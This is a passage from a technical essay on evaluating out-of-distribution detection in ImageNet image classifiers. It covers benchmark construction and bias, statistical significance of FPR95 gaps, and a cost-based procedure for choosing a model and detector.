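This left 5,879 images. No list exists of everything a deployed classifier might encounter, so the team could not sample classes at random and instead looked for varied and difficult ones. An FPR95 on NINCO therefore does not estimate the rate in actual use, and it depends heavily on which classes they included. Their best detector, a vision transformer with the Mahalanobis distance, accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which are easily confused with sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, which are easily confused with bagels.

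Several rankings changed between the older sets and NINCO. With softmax confidence, transformers pretrained with CLIP were the best detectors on the older sets, but ConvNeXt-B beat the best of them on NINCO, though by only 1.6 points. NINCO also contains different classes from the older sets, so contamination may not be the cause of these changes.

Accuracy remained informative on these cleaner images. With softmax confidence, FPR95 fell roughly linearly as accuracy rose. Bitterwolf and colleagues report that this linear relation disappeared when they gave each model its best detector. But among the twelve models trained only on the standard ImageNet, rho between accuracy and the best FPR95, calculated from their results, is still −0.72. The best FPR95 varied less between models, from 53.7% to 64.1%.

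They also assembled the 17 synthetic sets that Müller and Hein later used, with 400 images in each. They call these sets unit tests, after the small checks programmers run on software. Some of the sets contain plain black, white and grey images, which a broken or covered camera might produce. The team recommends reporting how many tests a detector fails, because a detector can fail one test completely and still have a good average. For a ConvNeXt pretrained on ImageNet-21k, ViM had a lower FPR95 on NINCO than softmax confidence (41.5% compared with 47.2%). Yet ViM accepted every black, white and grey image, while softmax confidence accepted none.

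### Images chosen to fool a ResNet-50

In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) made ImageNet-O difficult on purpose. They removed the 1,000 standard classes from a larger version of ImageNet and kept only the remaining images that a ResNet-50 confidently assigned to one of those classes. They then picked 2,000 clear pictures by hand.

An invented example shows how this kind of selection biases a comparison. Models A and B each accept 100 of 1,000 outliers, with 40 images in common. If a test set consists only of the 100 outliers that A accepts, A's error rate is 100% and B's is 40%, although both have an error rate of 10% on the full set. A weaker model C accepts 200 of the original outliers, including 60 of A's. Its error rate on the selected images is 60%, so it also looks better than A. A model's score on such a test depends partly on how much its mistakes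 resemble A's.

Every other model that Galil and colleagues compared on ImageNet-O outperformed ResNet-50. The original results are less one-sided. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a newly trained ResNet-50 and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, for which chance is 16.67%. The ResNet-50 scored 16.20%, but five other networks, including ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, scored lower, between 15.23% and 16.11%. The selected images therefore fool many networks besides the one used to find them. The order of these six networks means little because they all scored so close to chance.

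Larger and newer networks did better. ResNet-152 scored 18.00%, and DeiT-base, a vision transformer, scored 24.8%. Part of this improvement may be real, and part may come from newer designs making different mistakes from a ResNet-50, but we cannot separate the two using ImageNet-O.

### Near outliers, far outliers and pretraining

Model rankings can also differ between test sets because models differ in the kinds of outlier they detect well. The table shows FPR95 for the eight classifiers that Rozumnyi and colleagues compared, using the best of 21 detectors for each entry. Accuracy is higher than usual because they measured it with corrected ImageNet labels.

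| Model | Accuracy | iNaturalist plants | Places | NINCO | SSB-Hard | Fi-ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.9% | 31.4% | 64.9% | 59.4% | 73.1% | 80.2% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 89.1% | 1.7% | 41.1% | 26.3% | 46.9% | 69.2% |
| DINOv2-g | 89.1% | 0.9% | 27.1% | 29.3% | 48.5% | 68.7% |
| SwinV2-B | 89.2% | 1.3% | 35.2% | 32.0% | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 89.3% | 1.5% | 41.8% | 24.2% | 49.9% | 69.0% |
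| DINOv3-7B | 90.1% | 1.4% | 17.8% | 18.1% | 51.4% | 64.4% |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 90.3% | 0.8% | 30.4% | 17.0% | 41.8% | 67.8% |
| EVA02-L | 91.5% | 1.2% | 25.3% | 16.9% | 33.1% | 65.0% |

These figures give a correlation (rho) between accuracy and FPR95 of −0.92 on NINCO, −0.59 on the plants and −0.57 on SSB-Hard. ResNet-50, the least accurate model and the worst detector on every set, strengthens all three correlations. Without it, they are −0.88, −0.38 and −0.36. Seven models are too few to estimate any of these correlations precisely, but the results show how the same models can support different conclusions depending on the test outliers. The models also differ little on the plants, because all seven accept less than 2% of them as in-distribution.

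The distinction between near and far outliers does not fully explain the changes in ranking. DINOv3-7B ranked seventh on SSB-Hard and first on Fi-ImageNet-1k, though both sets consist largely of near outliers. Pretraining may be part of the reason. Five of the eight models had trained on labels from ImageNet-21k, the source of SSB-Hard's classes, but the two DINO models had not. The DINO models ranked sixth and seventh on ImageNet-OOD, a hand-checked set that also comes from ImageNet-21k.

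Bitterwolf and colleagues, however, looked for this kind of advantage on NINCO and did not find it. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k helped about as much with outlier classes missing from ImageNet-21k as with those it contained.

### Outliers from inside ImageNet

The test outliers in the last column of the table come from ImageNet's own labelling mistakes. An earlier project, ReImageNet, relabelled the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and left 2,597 of them without a class. Rozumnyi and colleagues had two annotators examine each of these, using a reverse image search, similar ImageNet classes and a description by the language model GPT-5.4. A third annotator joined when the first two disagreed.

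They accepted 655 images as outliers, found an ImageNet object in another 962, and left 980 as ambiguous. The 655 outliers show 522 different things, such as a tayra labeled "weasel" in ImageNet and a diesel locomotive labeled "electric locomotive". In tests that use the original labels, these images count as in-distribution, and a classifier that calls the tayra a weasel is marked correct.

EVA02-L accepts 65.0% of the Fi-ImageNet-1k outliers even with its best detector, almost four times its rate on NINCO. On ImageNet-1k-OOD, the hardest of the older sets, it accepts 48.2%. By AUROC, though, Fi-ImageNet-1k is no harder than ImageNet-1k-OOD, at 84.2% compared with 83.3%.

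These rates are weak evidence about ordinary outliers, because the benchmark includes only images that human labellers had already mislabelled. ImageNet's training images probably contain similar mistakes, so a classifier may have learned the class "weasel" partly from pictures of tayras. A detector would then have to reject images similar to some of those it was fitted to.

More accurate models still tended to do better. Rozumnyi and colleagues report a correlation of −0.61 between accuracy and FPR95 for 26 models, and rho for all 30 models they tested is −0.71. But DeiT3-B was more accurate than a ViT-B/16 (88.9% against 87.7%) and had a higher FPR95 (79.5% against 70.7%), though both are transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k. The lowest FPR95 among the 30 was 64.4%, so this test is still far from solved despite recent gains in accuracy.

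Some models do much better on this test when they are also given names of possible outliers. SigLIP2-g, which matches pictures with text as CLIP does, accepted 71.8% of the outliers when it was given only the names of the ImageNet classes. Adding names of similar things, suggested by GPT-5.4, lowered this to 51.3%. With the correct names of all 522 outlier concepts, it fell to 6.0%. A developer would not know those names in advance, but the result shows that SigLIP2-g can tell most of these outliers from the training classes.

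### When a gap is too small to count

A measured FPR95 also depends on which outliers happened to be in the sample. If a model's true rate is p and the test has n independent outliers, the standard error of the measured rate is

√(p(1 − p) / n) ≤ 1 / (2√n).

The limit on the standard error holds because p(1 − p) is never more than 1/4. For the 655 images of Fi-ImageNet-1k, the limit is 1.95 points, so a 95% confidence interval extends at most 3.8 points either way.

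The difference between two models is less certain than either rate alone. If each model had its own sample of 655 outliers, the standard error of the difference could be as large as 1.95 × √2 ≈ 2.8 points, and a gap would need to exceed about 5.4 points to be clearly more than chance. The 8.8-point gap between ViT-B/16 and DeiT3-B exceeds that threshold, but DINOv3-7B's 0.6-point lead over EVA02-L falls far below it.

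In practice both models see the same images, which allows a sharper test. Outliers that both models accept, or both reject, tell nothing about which is better. Let b be the number that only the first model accepts and d the number that only the second accepts. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired data, uses

z = (b − d) / √(b + d),

and a value beyond about ±2 is unlikely to be chance.

Suppose two models wrongly accept 450 and 425 of the same 655 outliers, a gap of 3.8 points. If the two results are treated as separate samples, the gap is only 1.5 standard errors. A paired test instead uses the outliers that only one model accepts. If the first model alone accepts 45 and the second alone accepts 20, z is 25/√65 ≈ 3.1, which is strong evidence of a difference. If those counts are 145 and 120, the gap is the same but z is only 1.5. Pairing therefore helps most when the models make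 similar mistakes. It requires each model's decision on each image, which tables of FPR95 do not provide.

The formula for the standard error also assumes that the outliers are independent. For NINCO's 5,879 images, it gives a standard error of at most 0.65 points. But the images come from only 64 classes, and a model that accepts one Galápagos fur seal will probably accept the next, so the uncertainty about how a model would do on new classes is larger. The formula also leaves out differences between training runs and the advantage of using the test images to pick the best of 21 detectors.

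Adding images from the same source reduces only the sampling error. Rozumnyi and colleagues drew 1,000 random samples of 655 images from each of the 14 other outlier sets. For a given model, FPR95 varied between samples from the same set with a standard deviation of 1.4 to 1.8 points on average. Between sets it varied by 12.7 to 16.4 points. Choosing a different test set therefore changed FPR95 roughly seven to eleven times as much as drawing a different sample.

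### Rejecting whatever the classifier gets wrong

All these tests treat the same images as outliers for every model. Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, propose that a detector should instead reject any image that its classifier would label wrongly. It should accept an image of a beagle, even a drawing, if the classifier labels it correctly, and reject it otherwise. It should also reject every image of an unknown class.

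In the flying fox example, both models' detectors would then be correct if "orange" counts as a valid label. The vision transformer's detector should accept the picture because the model labels it correctly, while the ResNet-50's should reject it because "squirrel monkey" is wrong.

Accuracy now helps to define the target. Suppose a test has 1,000 ID images and 100 outliers. A classifier with 80% accuracy gives its detector 800 images to accept and 300 to reject, while one with 90% accuracy gives 900 and 200. Averly and Chao set the threshold to accept 95% of the *correctly classified* ID images. If the first detector accepts 50% of the images it should reject and the second accepts 60%, the results are:

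| Accuracy | Correct labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 760 | 150 |
| 90% | 855 | 120 |

The more accurate model has the higher false-positive rate, but it gives more correct labels and fewer wrong ones. Comparing false-positive rates alone would wrongly favour the less accurate model, because the two rates are calculated on different sets of images.

The choice of detector may change too. Averly and Chao, like Krumpl and colleagues, found that softmax confidence works well for detecting misclassified images. Detection of unknown classes generally improved with the classifier's accuracy, except with some combinations of classifier and detector.

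## How to choose a model that must also detect outliers

If one model classifies familiar images more accurately and another detects outliers better, the right choice depends on how common outliers are and how much more harm it does to accept an outlier as familiar than to mislabel a familiar image.

### Counting both kinds of mistake

Suppose one of the two torchvision ResNet-50 models will receive 10,000 images, 1% of them outliers. The detector uses the maximum logit and a threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images. The expected number of mistakes can be calculated from the accuracy and FPR95 figures from Xiong and colleagues.

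| | v1 | v2 |
|---|---|---|
| ID images mislabelled, out of 9,900 | 2,358 | 1,889 |
| Outliers accepted, out of 100 | 53 | 85 |

The v2 model makes about 469 fewer classification errors but accepts about 32 more outliers, because its training recipe softens the labels. So v1 is the better choice only if accepting an outlier costs more than about 15 classification errors. For any share of outliers π, the break-even cost is

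(1 − π) / π × (difference in accuracy) / (difference in FPR95).

The table gives this cost, in classification errors per accepted outlier, for two detectors.

| Share of outliers | Maximum logit | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 149 | 1,828 |
| 1% | 15 | 181 |
| 10% | 1.3 | 16 |

With nearest-neighbour detection, v2 accepts only about three more outliers than v1 per 10,000 images when 1% of the images are outliers. Accepting an outlier would have to be extremely harmful to justify choosing v1.

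The calculation counts classification errors before the detector rejects any images. Each detector rejects 495 of the 9,900 ID images, and some of those are misclassified. If all the images v1 rejected were misclassified and none of v2's were, v2 would have 26 more errors than v1 among the accepted images. In the opposite case, it would have 964 fewer. Anyone who has both models can find the actual difference by counting the errors among the accepted images.

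Judging both models by a detector that suits only one of them is also unfair. The next table pairs the models with more suitable detectors and adds the ResNet-50 that Xiong and colleagues trained with their own recipe, AugRevise.

| Model and detector | ID images mislabelled | Outliers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| v1, NNGuide | 2,358 | 45 |
| AugRevise, NNGuide | 2,208 | 44 |
| v2, nearest neighbours | 1,889 | 55 |

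The AugRevise model makes fewer errors than v1 and accepts about as many outliers, so it is the better of the two however the two kinds of mistake are weighted. v2 makes 319 fewer errors than AugRevise but accepts 11 more outliers. AugRevise is the better choice if accepting one outlier is worse than making about 28 errors when outliers are 1% of the images, or 2.5 errors when they are 10%.

False alarms also matter if a person checks the rejected images. When 1% of images are outliers, v1 with NNGuide rejects about nine ID images for every outlier it catches, while v2 with the maximum logit rejects 32.

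### Calibration error as a warning sign

Testing on outliers takes work, so it would be useful to have a measurement on ID images that predicts detection better than accuracy does. One candidate is calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Krumpl and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.17 between calibration error and AUROC over their 56 ResNet-50 models, compared with 0.04 for accuracy. Most of this correlation comes from the adversarially trained models, for which it was −0.33. In the other families it was between −0.09 and zero. They conclude that no single ID measure is a reliable guide to detection.

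These correlations pool every detector and outlier group, which makes them smaller, as it did for accuracy. With one value per model, calculated from the published averages, rho between calibration error and mean FPR95 is 0.67 among the 27 models at least as accurate as the original recipe. Fourteen of these models have a calibration error below 5 points, and all fourteen except timm D have a mean FPR95 below 47%. The other 13 have larger calibration errors, and all have a mean FPR95 above 47%.

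Softened labels probably explain much of this pattern, since they can disturb both confidence and detection. Calibration error is much less useful for choosing among the ten recipes designed for high accuracy, where rho is −0.15. For example, timm C1 has a larger calibration error than timm A3 (22 points versus 7) but detects outliers better (an FPR95 of 48% versus 73%). A large calibration error is a reason to test a model more carefully, but not a basis for ranking the candidates.

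Developers can also reduce calibration error without improving detection. In *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration*, Hebbalaguppe, Shastry and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme case in which a program gives every scan it labels "malignant" the same confidence, equal to the share of those labels that are right. The program is well calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help to tell the right labels from the wrong ones. A common correction divides all logits by one fixed number, which changes calibration but not FPR95 when the maximum logit is the detection score. Calibration error is therefore informative only if it is measured on the uncorrected model.

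### How well confidence separates right from wrong labels

Another possible selection criterion is ID AUROC, Galil and colleagues' term for the probability that a model gives higher confidence to a random image it classifies correctly than to a random image it misclassifies. Among their 525 classifiers, its rank correlation with outlier detection performance was 0.4 to 0.5, lower than that of accuracy. But among the most accurate fifth, the correlation rose to between 0.54 and 0.77, well above that of accuracy in the same group.

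If the two quantities were jointly normal, the model with the higher ID AUROC would be the better detector in about 69% to 79% of pairs from that top fifth, compared with about 63% for the model with the higher accuracy. Computing ID AUROC takes minutes and requires no outliers, so it is a sensible way to rank a shortlist of accurate models before testing them properly.

ID AUROC, which measures how well a model's confidence separates its right labels from its wrong ones, can still fail badly as a guide to outlier detection. Galil and colleagues tested CLIP without any training on ImageNet and found that it detected outliers well but had a worse ID AUROC than other models. Adding a trained last layer or applying softmax reversed this, giving a much better ID AUROC and mediocre outlier detection. The correlations are also based on softmax confidence, so they are weak evidence about GRAM or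 distance-based detectors.

### Predictions from the arrangement of features

For the Mahalanobis distance, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, look for a predictor in the ID features themselves. They multiply two quantities:

- m, the number of directions in which features vary around a typical image, estimated from its 50 nearest neighbours;
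- |s|, the steepness with which the variance within classes falls from the widest direction to the narrowest.

A lower product was associated with better detection across pretrained models and versions of the Mahalanobis distance. Accuracy predicted detection less reliably, and a model that was over ten points more accurate than another often detected outliers no better.

Janiak and colleagues also use the product to decide how strongly to normalise the features. They replace each feature vector f with

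z = f / ‖f‖^β,

where β = 0 leaves the vector unchanged and β = 1 scales it to length 1. They then pick the β that gives the best product on ID images. For a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, average FPR95 over five outlier sets was 35.8%, compared with 47.7% for nearest neighbours, 40.7% for the maximum logit and 36.1% for ViM. The procedure usually beat both fixed settings, β = 0 and β = 1. But it applies only to Mahalanobis detectors, so it cannot tell a developer whether another kind would work better.

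Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, try to predict which kind of detector to use from eight measurements of neural collapse, the tendency of features late in training to bunch tightly around evenly spaced class means. They trained their predictor on VGG-13 networks to identify which of 22 detectors did well at different degrees of collapse, then used it to recommend about eight detectors for each of a set of ResNet-18 networks.

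A shortlist's score is its regret, which is how far its best detector falls short of the best of all 22 detectors. The table gives mean regret in units of AUGRC, an error measure that averages over thresholds.

| Outliers | Predicted shortlist | Random shortlist of the same size | Best single fixed detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 0.93 | 1.46 | 2.08 |
| Middle | 0.88 | 1.38 | 3.56 |
| Far | 0.50 | 1.43 | 2.57 |

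Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier emphasise that their method reduces regret by 55% to 80% compared with the best fixed detector. That comparison overstates the benefit, because regret is calculated using only the best of the eight recommended detectors, and a developer without outliers to test on would not know which one that is. Compared with random shortlists, the reduction is 36% to 65%. On 47 ImageNet models and on fine-tuned vision transformers, random shortlists did about as well as predicted ones, so the method is not yet useful for most of the models discussed here.

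The degree of neural collapse alone is not a reliable guide either. In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025), the ResNet-18 layers with stronger collapse had lower detection error. But *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that a training loss that forces each class into a tight cluster harms detection.

Two other approaches need more information than ID features. *MetaOOD* (2024) recommends a detector based on past results on benchmark datasets, using language-model summaries of the new dataset and model to find similar cases. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Zhang, Deng and Zheng, 2023) estimates detection quality on test images that are not labelled as ID or outliers. Its estimate correlated strongly with actual performance on a benchmark with 200 outlier datasets. The estimate could help monitor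 a system that is already receiving images.

### Training classes as stand-in outliers

A developer can also make outliers out of the training data. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, do this to choose a detector's settings:

1. Remove some classes at random and train a new network on the rest.
2. Treat the removed classes as outliers, and measure how well the detector rejects them at various settings.
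3. Repeat with other random choices of classes, and keep the settings with the best average result.
4. Use those settings with the original network, which has trained on all the classes.

The table compares this with the usual practice of tuning on a separate set of real outliers, using AUROC for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. VRA and PLF reshape the network's activations as ReAct does, but VRA has three settings and PLF has seven, while ReAct has one.

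| Detector | Near, real outliers | Near, removed classes | Far, real outliers | Far, removed classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 77.38% | 77.44% | 93.67% | 92.64% |
| Nearest neighbours | 71.10% | 71.48% | 90.18% | 89.93% |
| VRA | 77.75% | 75.29% | 94.89% | 91.85% |
| PLF | 76.82% | 78.08% | 95.27% | 91.90% |

For the simpler detectors, using removed classes as outliers worked about as well as using real outliers. The flexible detectors lost about three points on far outliers, probably because classes from the same dataset are near outliers and provide little information about far ones.

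The main drawback is the amount of extra training. For ImageNet, Mondal and colleagues tried removing six different numbers of classes, with five random choices of classes for each, which required training 30 extra networks. They tuned detectors for a fixed network and did not compare networks. The same splits could in principle rank training recipes too, but each recipe would need its own set of extra networks.

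### A procedure for choosing

None of these predictors is reliable enough to replace a test on outliers. The following procedure uses ID measurements to limit how many models need that test.

1. Set a minimum accuracy and drop the models below it, since Li and colleagues found accuracy most informative among weaker models. Keep some models that are a few points below the most accurate, including at least one trained without softened labels.
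2. Order the remaining models by ID AUROC, and note any with a large calibration error. Knowledge distillation, which trains a network to imitate another network's outputs, is a point in a model's favour. In matched pairs of models, Galil and colleagues found that it consistently improved detection.
3. Test every remaining model with several detectors, and treat each combination as a separate candidate. Include at least one detector based on logits and one on distances. One pass through the images provides the logits and features for most detectors, so 20 combinations of five models and four detectors need only five passes.
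4. Use clean outliers of several kinds: near, far and synthetic, along with some from the place where the system will run. Those might be blurred frames, empty scenes or objects that staff have already reported.
5. Before tuning anything, divide the outliers into a tuning set and a final test set. Divide them by class or source, not image by image, so that pictures of the same object do not end up in both sets.
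6. Tune and compare the combinations on the tuning set, and test only the chosen one or two on the final set. Report FPR95 with a confidence interval for each kind of outlier, since a gap of a few points may be sampling error.
7. Put the results into the cost calculation, using the lowest and highest plausible shares of outliers. If one combination wins at both ends, the exact share does not matter.

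Testing each model with each detector is important because a detector that works well with one model can work poorly with another. Galil and colleagues compared softmax confidence with ODIN, which divides the logits by a temperature and slightly alters the input image. ODIN improved detection for most models but worsened it for some. For ViT-L/32-384, their best model, ODIN raised AUROC by 0.4% on the easiest outliers and by 9% on the hardest.

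The detectors considered for an accurate ImageNet model should include the normalised Mahalanobis distance. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that it was the best detector in 34% of their ImageNet tests, more often than any other, while the ordinary Mahalanobis distance was best in 6%.

A comparison of models needs outliers of very different difficulty, because the models' ranking can change with difficulty even when the detector stays the same. When Galil and colleagues used softmax confidence as the detector, the rankings on the easiest and median outliers had a correlation of 0.85, but the correlation between the rankings on the easiest and hardest outliers was only 0.38.

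### Using a second model as the detector

One model can label the images while another detects outliers. In the ResNet-50 example, v2 could supply the labels, and v1 with NNGuide could accept or reject each image. If 1% of the images were outliers, this combination would make 1,889 classification errors and accept 45 outliers, fewer than the 55 that v2 accepts with nearest neighbours.

Using v1 to detect outliers and v2 to classify requires a second network pass for every image. Catching about ten more outliers takes 10,000 extra passes, or nearly 1,000 for each additional outlier caught. If 10% of the images were outliers, it would take about 100 for each. The v1 detector also rejects ID images that look unusual to v1, and v2 might have labelled many of those correctly, so the wrong labels among accepted images need to be recounted for the combined system.

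A large pretrained network may make a better separate detector than another ordinary classifier. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) fit detectors to the features that such networks extract from unlabelled ID images, without fine-tuning the networks. One detector is the Mahalanobis distance to a single Gaussian. The other, ReSCOPED, trains a small network to score how typical each feature vector is. With features from DINOv3-L, ReSCOPED reached an AUROC of 94.3% at separating CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images. The relative Mahalanobis distance had reached 81% on this test with an ordinary classifier's features.

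The gap between ReSCOPED and the simpler detector almost disappeared with the largest networks, so a developer who can run one of those could start with the Mahalanobis distance. ReSCOPED itself needs little compute. It has about 8 million parameters, trains in two minutes on one GPU, and took 5.4 milliseconds per input in a test with a language model. But the time per input excludes the pretrained network, which Barkley and colleagues assume is already running for the main task. A separate image detector would have to run that network too, and a large vision transformer could take longer than the classifier itself.

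Using one network for both tasks avoids most of the extra computation. A developer can leave the network's features unchanged, train a classification layer on them, and run the outlier detector on them too, though classification accuracy may be lower than with fine-tuning. *BootOOD* (2025) adds a separate output to the classifier for detecting outliers, which reduces interference between the two tasks.

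A separate detector needs the same testing as any other. The best CLIP model that Galil and colleagues tried detected outliers better than 96% of the other models on average, but it fell below the median on the hardest outliers. They suspect that similar names are a cause, since the text "monarch butterfly" also partly fits other butterflies. *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (2025) compared outlier detection across several models that match images with text, using the same prompts and scoring rule, and found considerable differences.

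A system can also use two detectors and reject an image if either one does. This helps if one is good at near outliers and the other at far ones. If each accepts 97.5% of ID images, at least 95% will pass both, because the two together can reject at most 5%. The stricter limit on false alarms makes each detector miss more outliers on its own, so only a test can show whether the combination is better.

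### When later outliers differ from the test outliers

The whole procedure is open to the objection that the outliers a developer collects may not resemble the ones the system receives later. Mondal and colleagues found that even the ranking of detectors can change with the outliers used for tuning. They tested a nearest-neighbour detector on an ImageNet ResNet-50, with iNaturalist photographs as the outliers. Its AUROC was 63.79% when they chose the number of neighbours using images of random noise, and 86.37% when they used slightly altered ID images. A developer who had tuned only on noise could have rejected a good detector because of one badly chosen setting.

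This is a good reason not to trust a single tuning set, but choosing without any outliers also relies on assumptions about what the model will encounter. Varied tests at least reveal failures on the kinds of image they include. A developer can check whether a choice works on new kinds of outlier by leaving out one kind at a time, picking the best combination on the others, and testing it on the kind left out.

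The worst result matters as well as the average. Suppose combination X has FPR95 values of 20%, 25% and 90% on three kinds of outlier, and Y has 45%, 50% and 45%. X has a slightly better average (45% compared with 47%), but it would fail almost completely if most later outliers were of the third kind. Y is the safer choice when nobody knows which kind to expect.

After deployment, the images the system receives can replace some of the guesswork, as long as someone checks a random sample of the accepted images as well as the rejected ones. With v2 and nearest neighbours, if 1% of images are outliers, a person would find one outlier in about every 12 rejected images but only one in about 170 accepted images. A test that used only outliers from the rejected images would make the detector look far better than it is, because it already catches all of them.
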